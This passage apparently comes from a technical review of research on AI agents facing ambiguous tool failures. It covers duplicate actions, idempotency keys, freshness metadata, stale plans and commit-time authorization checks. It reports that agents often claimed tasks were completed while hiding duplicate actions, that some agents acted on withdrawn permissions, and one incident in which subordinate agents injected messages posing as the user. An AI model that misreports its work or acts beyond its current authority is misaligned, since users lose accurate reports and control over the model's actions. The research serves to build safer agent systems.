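All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a request still in progress produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lookups with a documented lag, and they counted the lag from the error message when they should have counted it from the later, unknown time when the request completed.

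Having no lookup led to fewer duplicates. The strong models duplicated 13% of actions that they couldn't look up, compared with 28% when lookups were up to date and 31% when they lagged. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator. The comparison overstates the benefit of asking for help, because the simulated operator could see what had happened and always answered truthfully.

### Keys, waiting and hidden retries

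In the original set-up, only billing and one social network accepted idempotency keys. Li then let every action that could produce a duplicate accept one and changed nothing else. For four models, these are the shares of runs with a duplicate:

| Fault | Original services | Keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the agent got a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| The action took effect, but the agent got a server error | 21% | 6% |
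| The request was still in progress at the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The service completed half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Overall, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to. In the last row, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check, so only a key sent with the first request can prevent a duplicate.

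The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Li examined retries of requests that were still in progress. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In another 56, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of these retries produced a duplicate. In two others, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

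Li also tested software that held back each retry for a set time and then looked up the result. *Exactly-once success* means every required action happened the required number of times and the agent damaged nothing else. The times are simulated minutes per run.

| Policy | Original request completes after 90 seconds | Original request takes from 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% success, 2.9 min | 34% success, 2.8 min |
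| Wait 1 minute, then look | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys accepted everywhere | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

Waiting works better than keys when the delay is short and the software waits longer than it. When delays are long and unpredictable, even waiting an hour isn't enough. The exact figures in the last column depend on the range of delays Li chose.

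Many programs retry failed requests automatically before the model sees an error. When Li added up to three such retries, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever an action succeeds but the reply is lost, the automatic retry repeats the action before the model can check whether it went through.

A safeguard can also make a model less careful. One version of the software told the model that it would check for an existing result before allowing an identical retry. That check couldn't detect requests in progress either. With it in place, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about such requests in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The planner overestimated what the layer around it could catch.

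Agents seldom reported the duplicate actions. Of 1,279 runs with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Agents were cautious partly because their instructions ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve, with most of the increase in the weaker models. The agent program made little difference, with duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs for three commercial programs and 26% for a minimal one.

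### Scoring the decision in every history

An unjustified retry can still turn out well if the first request happened to fail. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scored single decisions against every history consistent with what the model had seen. The model had asked a tool to perform an action, such as creating a software release, and the request had timed out. A lookup then found nothing. The prompt explained that the lookup could be out of date and that the original request might still complete. The model could retry with or without a key, wait, stop and report completion, or leave the matter unresolved.

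The scoring program replayed each choice in three histories, in which the original request had failed, was still in progress, or had completed without yet appearing in the lookup. A retry counts as justified in either of two cases:

- The key it carries guarantees that the service won't perform the action again.
- In every history that fits the evidence, the original request has ended without any effect and can't take effect later.

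Retrying with the original key is correct in all three histories. Retrying with a different key or no key is correct only if the original request failed, and it creates a duplicate in the other two histories.

Liu and colleagues used this method to test how easily a model loses track of the right key. The prompt always gave the original key. In some versions it also showed a second key, which offered no protection, and only the description of this useless key varied. These are the decisions of GPT-5.6 Luna, 40 for each version:

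| Description of the second key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the useless key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, retried with the original key in all 40 decisions for every version. For Luna, the pattern held with new phrasings. It used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the second key was described as a kind of "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when it was described as another "key string". The word "recovery" may have suggested that the key was meant for this situation, so the descriptions differed in meaning as well as style. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and the study used only four tasks.

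The second and third versions in the table had the same number of duplicates, but Luna left 18 of 40 tasks unresolved in one version and only 1 in the other, so a count of duplicates alone would not show the difference.

A model that makes good single decisions can still make mistakes over a longer run. In a separate set of 128 decisions, Sol treated the outcome as unresolved every time. In LIMBO, a model with the same name could check again and act again, and it duplicated 65% of the actions that were still in progress. The tasks and settings differed, but an agent in a longer run also has more chances to conclude that the request failed.

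### Looking before retrying

Developers can build the lookup into the software around the model. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that checks the result after any ambiguous error, retries only if the action seems not to have happened, and attaches an idempotency key. The check passes only if the result is complete. For example, an invoice's row must exist and contain the right amount.

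The experiment consisted of 300 trials with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone out, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Every wrapped run at that level counted as a success, including those with duplicates, so the success rate alone would not have revealed them.

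The baseline was weak because its instructions told the model to retry without checking and to omit keys. Many of the models in LIMBO check without a wrapper. The main comparison also can't separate the effect of the key from the effect of the check.

A smaller test on the customer task compared the complete wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The version without retries did at least as well, with 80% success and 20% duplicates, compared with 72% and 28% for the complete wrapper. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from checking and that each retry adds another chance of a fault.

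### Keys that depend on the clock

Their wrapper calculates the key from the action itself:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash turns its inputs into a fixed code, so the same inputs always give the same key and any change to them gives a different one. The payload is the request's content. The timestamp bucket is the time rounded to some interval, whose length Mansoor and colleagues don't give.

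Suppose the interval is five minutes. The agent sends the $80 charge at 12:04:50, gets no answer, and retries at 12:05:20. The first attempt falls in the bucket that starts at 12:00 and the retry in the one that starts at 12:05, so their keys differ. If the first charge is still in progress, the check finds nothing, the service treats the retry as a new payment, and the customer pays $160.

The opposite error happens within a bucket. A customer orders two identical $20 gift cards, and the agent charges for one at 12:01 and the other at 12:03. Both requests have the same key, so the service charges $20 once and returns the first request's result for the second. The agent then believes it has collected $40.

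If the first request is equally likely to come at any point in a bucket of length *B*, a retry *d* seconds later gets a new key with probability *d*/*B*, if *d* is shorter than *B*. Two intended actions *g* seconds apart share a key with probability 1 − *g*/*B*, or never if *g* is at least *B*.

| Length of bucket | Retry after 30 seconds gets a new key | Two intended charges 2 minutes apart share a key |
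|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 97% |

Longer buckets make duplicates rarer and lost payments more common, and no length removes both errors.

In Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm, the wrapper uses one key for all its own attempts, so a change in the time can't give them different keys. The first error arises if the key is recalculated, for instance because the program restarts or because the wrapper gives up and the planner proposes the same charge again. Two intended charges can be merged even if neither key is recalculated.

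Leaving timestamps out of an idempotency key solves only part of the problem. The AWS guidance *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* warns that timestamps and random identifiers generated at retry time give the retry a different key from the original attempt. It recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request content. However, requests for two identical gift cards in one workflow would still share a key. A language model may also reword an email when it retries, which would change the key.

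The content of a request can't show whether it is a retry or a second purchase, so the software has to record that when the planner decides to act:

1. For each intended action, the software creates a random key and saves it with the exact request before sending anything.
2. Every attempt uses the saved key and the saved request, even after a restart.
3. A second intended action gets its own key, even if everything else about it is the same.
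4. If no answer has come by the time the service may delete the key, the software stops retrying and finds out what happened some other way.

Under this rule, the $80 charge keeps its key at 12:05:20, and the two gift cards have different keys. When the planner proposes a charge again after a timeout, it must identify the saved action it is retrying. The software should supply the key, since models sometimes change it. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* similarly advises users of the company's payment service to save one key per operation if they retry across restarts. After 24 hours without an answer, it advises them to investigate instead of retrying with either the old key or a new one.

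### Simulated faults and real services

Real services differ in how long they keep idempotency keys. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives 30 minutes for its billing service. An agent that waits an afternoon for someone to approve the next step could therefore retry safely with Stripe but not with Chargebee.

An idempotency key can prevent a duplicate without revealing the outcome. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the API saves the first response to a key, even a server error, and returns it to every retry with that key. Li proves that retrying with one key until an answer arrives is always safe and always finishes the job, but the proof assumes that the service returns the original outcome. An agent that keeps getting a saved error has to look up the payment to find out whether it went through.

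Some services ignore keys. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on twelve simulated tasks in which the reply was lost after the action had taken effect. Automatic retries produced duplicates in 53% of runs. Adding keys lowered this only to 45%, because nine of the twelve services ignored them. The three that used them had no duplicates.

All of these experiments injected faults, so their duplicate rates apply only to runs where something has already gone wrong. Field data are scarce. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, examined 52,953 shell commands that coding agents ran for a team of six developers, of which 81 (about one in 650) reached a time limit. At least 27 of the 81 were loops the agent had written to wait for a build or another job. The timeout rate for commands on a developer's computer is also a poor guide to the rate for payments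 or emails.

Yang and colleagues also found that the result a command reports isn't always reliable. They ran 156 commands that normally ask the user a question, with nobody there to reply. Of these, 18 reported success without doing what they were supposed to do.

Nobody has published how often real timeouts are caused by a lost request, a lost reply or a request still in progress. In LIMBO, the strongest models produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs with a lost reply and 56% of runs with a request in progress. Two companies with the same agent and the same number of timeouts could therefore have duplicate rates that differ about a hundredfold.

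## Tests of remedies: timestamps, version numbers and checks at the moment of action

An idempotency key stops an agent from doing something twice, but it doesn't indicate what the agent is allowed to do. Some remedies for outdated permissions give the planner better information, and others recheck each action as it takes effect. Researchers have tested the second kind much more thoroughly.

### A freshness record

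When the release agent reads its mode at call 10, the gate could attach freshness metadata to the answer:

| Field | Entry | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Production is writable | A disagreement with another reading |
| Source | The gate's mode record, read directly | A line that really came from a summary, a document or the agent's own guess |
| Version | 7 | Any later change, even one that somebody has since reversed |
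| Time read | 14:00, at call 10 | An old reading that a recent message happens to repeat |
| Expiry | Call 15 | A reading that nobody has renewed |

The software around the planner can compare the expiry with the current call number without contacting another system. To check a version number, it has to fetch the current one and compare the two.

Suppose the freeze raises the version to 8 and lifting it raises the version to 9. An agent that reads the mode at call 10 and again at call 26 gets "writable" both times, and can tell only from the version numbers that a freeze came in between. During the freeze, the engineers may have changed something the prepared release depends on.

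The expiry could have allowed the release to go out. After the refusal at call 14, the agent believed that production was read-only and never checked again. If the refusal had come with a record that expired after five calls, the agent would have made three extra calls to reread the mode, at calls 19, 24 and 29, found production writable on the third, and deployed at call 30. With a ten-call expiry, it would have made two extra calls, at calls 24 and 34, and deployed at call 35.

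An expiry is less effective against a stale permission. The reading from call 10 would have remained valid until call 15, so the agent would still have proposed the deployment during the freeze.

Putting these fields in the prompt may not be enough, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often misjudged when to repeat a lookup even with timestamps. The surrounding software can make the comparison and flag expired readings for the model.

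### Sending, asking and inserting

A new mode can reach the planner in three ways, with different results for the release agent:

| Method | Learns of the freeze | Learns that it has ended | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate sends a notice of each change | Call 12 | Call 25 | Software that detects and sends every change |
| The agent asks before it deploys | Call 14 | When it next asks, if it does | One call per question |
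| The software inserts the current mode before every model call | Call 12 | Call 25 | Some context every time, mostly to repeat old news |

In the experiments on withdrawn permission, timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorized changes by the strongest models, while a status tool mainly helped the one model that regularly used it. Relying on an agent to ask is difficult because, as Brady (2026) explains in *Springdrift*, the agent has to decide whether to check before it has the information that would show whether checking is worthwhile.

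Springdrift, software for running an agent over weeks or months, uses the third method. At the start of each work cycle, it builds a block of text called the sensorium from live records and puts it in the system prompt, without calling a tool or querying the model. The block contains the time, waiting inputs, scheduled jobs, recent performance, work that other agents are doing, and current tasks. The sensorium shares a budget of 8,000 characters, about 2,000 tokens, with the agent's identity and memories. If space runs out, the software shortens the less important parts but always keeps the sensorium.

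Brady ran one copy of Springdrift for one user over 23 days, 19 of them working days. The agent made 3,797 tool calls, of which 3.6% failed, and the software classed 77.5% of 494 log entries as successes. The agent's safety checks changed or rejected 37% of the items they evaluated. Brady attributes this rate to ongoing development and adjustment of the thresholds.

None of these figures measures whether the sensorium kept the agent's beliefs up to date. Brady didn't compare the agent's behavior with and without the sensorium, or count actions based on outdated information. The only before-and-after evidence is informal. Earlier versions greeted the user without regard to the time of day, didn't mention previous work when a session resumed, and delegated jobs without knowing whether the receiving agent was working properly. The sensorium's listed contents also don't include permissions, so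 the deployment tested the delivery method only on other kinds of state.

Inserted state covers only what its designers thought to include, as one incident shows. A tool let subordinate agents put messages into the main agent's input as if the user had written them. The main agent eventually noticed odd patterns in the conversation, but its status information had shown nothing unusual.

One Springdrift cycle that Brady describes lasted 56 seconds and contained six model calls and five tool calls. The software assembles the sensorium before the first call, so a freeze during the cycle could go unnoticed until the next cycle. Inserting the mode before every model call would close most of that gap. Inserting a full 2,000-token block each time would add 80,000 tokens to a 40-call task, whereas a 50-token freshness record would add 2,000. Placing the record at the end of the context, instead of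 in the system prompt, would also leave the cached beginning of the request unchanged.

*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to robots. After every action that changes the world, the software requires a fresh observation before the next action that depends on it. The rule also applies when it is unclear whether the action went through, and the robot stops after repeated failures to get an observation. This requires more planner calls and slows the work.

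### Marking a belief as uncertain

*Live Reference Resolution for Autonomous Agent Beliefs* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a rule for cases where the source of a fact doesn't respond. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing and reports no experiments.

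Under Morrison's rule, an agent stores the name of a fact, such as whether production is writable, and the name of its one authoritative source, but not the value. It looks up the value just before it acts. A running system takes precedence over an automatically generated file, which takes precedence over a document maintained by hand.

The answer must include its source, how recent the information is, and a label showing whether the source read it directly, presumed it or inferred it without verification. Nobody may later relabel a guess as a direct reading. This rule would have helped in the rent-review case, where an agent's guess became a condition in its own notes.

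If the source is unreachable, the value fails verification or the reading is too old, the belief becomes *uncertain*, as does every belief that depends on it. The agent must not use its last reading instead, even with low confidence. If an action is high-stakes or irreversible, the agent must stop or ask for help. For low-stakes, reversible actions, it may sometimes use a stored value, for example when a later check would catch an error.

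If the gate's mode service fails at call 13, the release agent can no longer rely on "production is writable", so it must not deploy, but it can keep testing on staging. The same rule is useful for restrictions, because once the reading from the refusal expires, "production is read-only" also becomes uncertain and the agent has a reason to check the mode again.

Looking up the mode just before deploying still leaves time for an engineer to order a freeze before the deployment takes effect. The lookup also does not show whether the plan is still sound.

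### Why fresh state doesn't make an old plan valid

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a shipment from version 3 of a customer's order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent picks up the job, retrieves the latest plan and the latest version of the order, and ships the goods, even though the latest plan was based on version 3.

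In 30 trial workflows with no check on plans, only 3 agents carrying out the plan held an outdated copy of the requirement. In 15 others, the agent held the new requirement but took the wrong action because it followed a plan made from the old one. In 10 more, the agent corrected for the old plan. Chen and colleagues chose this way of counting after looking at the results, so they treat the counts as motivation for their later tests.

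Their system, PlanFence, attaches to each plan the exact identifiers of the records it came from. Before a protected action, it follows these links back to the inputs that the developer has declared relevant. For each input *x*, it compares three versions:

F(x) = C(x) = H(x)

F is the version the plan used, C is the version the acting agent holds, and H is the current version according to the input's owner. In the shipping example, F is 3 while C and H are both 4. An ordinary freshness check compares only C and H, so it finds no mismatch. PlanFence detects that F differs and requests a new plan. If the new plan also fails, or if a link is missing, PlanFence blocks the action.

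Recording which input versions a plan relied on matters more than the version comparison itself. Chen and colleagues gave an existing checker, S-Bus, 30 plans whose inputs had changed before a second agent took over. S-Bus detected none of the conflicts using only the second agent's own reading history. When they also supplied the record of the plan's input versions, it detected all 30.

In one comparison, the researchers replayed recorded decisions in 30 workflows with 11 protected actions each, and changed a relevant input before every action. Two controls that checked at most whether the agent's copies were fresh acted on an obsolete plan all 330 times. PlanFence and three other systems that checked the plan's inputs never did. The test shows that freshness checks cannot catch this error, but it doesn't measure how often the error occurs, because the researchers made the changes deliberately.

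The tests with live models are harder to interpret. In 30 workflows with five agents each, a freshness-only control took the wrong action every time, while PlanFence completed every task. But that control refreshed its information only after the model had chosen its action. In a separate test, the acting agent received fresh inputs before choosing, and it acted correctly in 28 of 30 workflows without any check on the plan. All 30 tasks still failed because another agent, the auditor, read old state and issued an incorrect action afterwards. PlanFence passed the checked inputs on to the auditor, so its advantage came partly from informing every agent that needed to know.

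### When broadcasting is cheaper

PlanFence asks the owners of the inputs whenever an action is ready. The alternative is to announce every change to every agent. With *N* agents and ρ changes per protected action, the announcements take about ρ(N − 1)a bytes per action, where *a* is the size of one announcement. Checking *d* inputs once takes about *dq* bytes, where *q* is the size of a question and its answer. The two cost the same when:

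ρ = dq / ((N − 1)a)

Suppose there are five agents and one relevant input, and a question and its answer together are four times the size of an announcement. Broadcasting and checking then produce equal traffic at one change per action. Adding agents increases the traffic from broadcasting, and adding inputs increases the traffic from checking.

The measured delays followed a similar pattern. Over simulated mobile connections, broadcasting delayed each action by 52 milliseconds when changes were rare and by 1,196 milliseconds when there were about 16 per action. PlanFence took between 143 and 237 milliseconds throughout. Broadcasting was as fast or faster when there was up to about one change per action, and PlanFence was faster when there were four or more.

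An engineer might freeze production twice a day while the agents take hundreds of actions, so broadcasting the mode probably takes less communication than checking it before every action. The difference between the two methods is smaller for a shared budget, which falls with every call.

PlanFence doesn't guarantee that the inputs are still current when the action takes effect. In one live test, an input changed after PlanFence approved the action but before the action took effect. Frequent changes can also stop work altogether. When replanning took two seconds and relevant inputs changed twice a second, PlanFence blocked all 30 attempts. It completed all 30 when equally frequent changes affected only unrelated data.

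### Authority epochs

A version number can also record changes in what an agent may do. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls this number an authority epoch. Suppose a trading agent gets permission for an order at epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence about market conditions then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which raises the epoch to 42. A gate that compares epochs rejects the order and requires a new decision, whereas a program that treats the order as already approved submits it. Nobody edited the policy, so a system that checked only for policy edits would have missed the change.

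An epoch doesn't cover everything that can invalidate an approval. An agent might be allowed to place orders up to $10,000 and have compliance clearance for one order of $8,000. If the compliance department withdraws that clearance, neither the agent's general authority nor the epoch changes. Shajari proposes a second number for such changes but hasn't implemented it. The prototype rejected outdated orders at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker.

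Comparing epochs before sending the order leaves the same gap as looking up the mode before deploying, because the state can change between the check and the action. To close the gap, the service that carries out the order has to compare the epochs and act in one indivisible step, or otherwise block changes between the two.

### Checking authority at the commit

Santos-Grueiro calls the stronger requirement commit-time authorization. When an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover it:

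- A live approval names this exact action.
- The facts that the approval assumed, such as the version of a support ticket, still hold.
- Any earlier steps it depends on have finished.
- The request matches what the owner approved, including its target and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the run or branch that the action belongs to.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 when a ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version and later revokes it. A program that checks each condition separately finds that approval 3 is live and that a claim from approval 4 names the current version, so it allows the change even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases.

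CommitGate, the system that enforces the rule, first looks for one complete justification, using signed statements from the services that own the facts. The service that makes the change then checks again while it holds the write lock, so nothing relevant can change between this check and the write.

A lock in the ticket service can't stop a separate approval service from revoking an approval, so the approval service issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for the exact action. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. Like a lease, an unused reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the owner revokes the original approval.

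### What the earlier checks missed

Santos-Grueiro compared five set-ups in which one service held the approval and another held the ticket. For each combination of set-up and case, five models each prepared the request three times, and all 15 runs had the same outcome.

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unauthorized change | Unauthorized change |
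| Version check on the ticket alone | Unauthorized change | Unauthorized change |
| The sending program rereads the approval and the ticket | Refused | Unauthorized change |
| A second reread, separate from the write | Refused | Unauthorized change |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

All five set-ups allowed the change when the approval was still valid or a new one had replaced it. The version check on the ticket failed in both columns because the ticket never changed. Rereading the approval fixed the failure in the first column but could not catch a withdrawal that came after the reread.

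A second comparison tested each form of protection on 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions, using three systems in which a single service owned all the relevant state. Rereading the target before acting let 9 of the unauthorized actions through, including all three in which authority disappeared after the check. CommitGate with an atomic check blocked all 12, as did an atomic check built directly into the service. The protection therefore comes from checking the complete rule and making the change in one step. CommitGate mostly adds convenience, since several services can share its logic and it identifies missing evidence.

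Santos-Grueiro deliberately placed the withdrawals at the critical moment, and the models had no further decisions to make afterward. The results show which designs can fail, but not how often approvals change in that short interval. A test with LangChain suggests that the interval can be long in practice. LangChain shows the ticket's state when the model requests a write, waits for a person's approval, and then runs the write without rereading the ticket. In 23 runs in which the owner changed something during that wait, LangChain applied 28 unauthorized writes. The matching runs with CommitGate had none. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so notifying it could not have prevented the unauthorized writes.

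### Delays and competing writers

CommitGate's signed statements and selection logic added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first stage, compared with a simpler program that applied the same rule. The whole process, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and a company with no such check today should expect a delay closer to that. Both delays are short compared with the time a model takes to choose an action.

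Competition for the same record causes many more restarts. When 16 programs tried to change one ticket at the same time, one succeeded and 15 had to start again, because the first write gave the ticket a new version. Longer reservations didn't help, since the other 15 were tied to a version that no longer existed. When the programs worked on different tickets, nearly all succeeded if their reservations lasted a second.

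Very short reservations also caused failures. On one desktop computer, almost none of the 16 programs finished within 100 milliseconds, even on separate tickets. A longer reservation avoids this but extends the time in which a revoked approval can still take effect. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during that time only in a model with artificial clock steps.

### A valid approval for an outdated file

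In the deployment that Santos-Grueiro describes, the software package stayed the same and the owner withdrew the approval. An approval can also remain valid after the file it covers has changed. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, tested a system in which several agent sessions share files and wait for permission to change them. One session read a file and requested approval to write to it. A second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the system released the first session's write, it checked the user, the path, the type of operation and the version of the permission, which were all valid. It did not check the version of the file, so that write replaced the newer version.

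This happened in the only live run that released a valid approval after the file had changed. That run shows the failure is possible, and Zhang and colleagues used scripted cases to test the fix. Of 300 approvals, 160 were for an outdated version of the file, 40 were for the current version, and 100 had been outdated until somebody approved the write again. The original method applied all 300 writes. A method that also compared file versions refused the 160 outdated writes and applied the other 140.

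A time limit on approvals can't replace the comparison. A short limit rejects writes that a careful reviewer took a while to approve, and a long one leaves time for another session to change the file. The comparison also has to be atomic with the write, for the same reason as in the CommitGate tests.

A service needs to check both the target's version and the approval in the same step. The version check would have stopped this overwrite but not the revoked deployment, and the approval check would have stopped only the deployment.

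### What each remedy protects

| Remedy | Prevents unauthorized effects | Reduces wasted proposals | Reveals that a restriction has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of each change | No, because it can come too late or go unheeded | Yes, if it arrives in time | Yes |
| Status tool | No | Only if the agent asks | Only if the agent asks |
| Current mode inserted before every model call | No | Yes | Yes |
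| Check on the plan's inputs | Not fully, because they can change after the check | No, because the agent has already made its proposal | No |
| Atomic check at the commit | Yes, for every action that passes through it | No | No |

With only a commit check, the release agent would have wasted its proposal at call 14 and never released the new version, as in the original example. Attaching a reason to the refusal would help the agent avoid repeating the call, but the agent still would not learn that the freeze had ended.

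With only notices, the agent would have learned of the freeze at call 12 and deployed at call 25. But if an engineer had ordered a second freeze while that deployment was on its way, nothing would have stopped it.

Combining notices with a commit check is better than using either alone because each limits the damage when the other falls short. With a commit check in place, a lost notice leads to a refused call or a delayed release instead of an unauthorized one. Developers can therefore use simple, lightweight notices and reserve resource-intensive guarantees for the commit. MasuGate already provides such a guarantee for shared budgets.

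### Versions that cover too much

A commit check rejects valid work if its version number covers unrelated facts. Shajari's prototype keeps one epoch for everything a given agent may do on behalf of a given person. A change to the agent's email permissions would therefore invalidate a queued order. Granting a new permission would also invalidate the order, since the epoch rises whenever the agent gains or loses authority.

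The same problem appeared in the CommitGate tests because each approval covered a whole ticket. A change to a field the agent had never read caused three refusals for each of four models and four for the fifth. In another test, counters that covered an entire service caused nine harmless actions to be refused. All nine went through when each approval listed only the facts it depended on.

In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give every fact and permission its own version and record which depend on which. Suppose a user has approved flights for passengers A and B, each with a price limit of $100, and then changes B's travel date. The system cancels the approval for B's old flight and leaves A's booking alone. If B's new flight costs $120, the system asks the user only about B's limit, because the new price is up to date but not authorized.

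In tests on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, this approach improved both safety and task success for all three models. It requires developers to write out the dependencies for each kind of task. Omitting a dependency is worse than including an unnecessary one, because the omission leaves an old permission in force rather than leading to an extra question.

### When the source is wrong

All of these remedies work only if the authoritative record is right. Morrison acknowledges that live lookups move trust to the source without removing the need for it. CommitGate depends on honest statements from the services that own the facts, on a policy that lists every relevant condition, and on every protected action passing through the check.

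Freshness metadata can't reveal an error in the record itself. In the project-management experiment with a corrupted record, an agent that reread a false entry would have received the false value from the correct source, with the latest version number and a new expiry.

A source can also be correct but unreachable. If uncertainty blocks every high-stakes action, anyone who can cut the agent off from the source can stop its work. Morrison considers being stopped better than acting on old information, but warns that the agent must still be able to ask a person to decide when the source is unavailable. If the release agent's mode service and its approval requests run on the same server, a failure of that server disables both.
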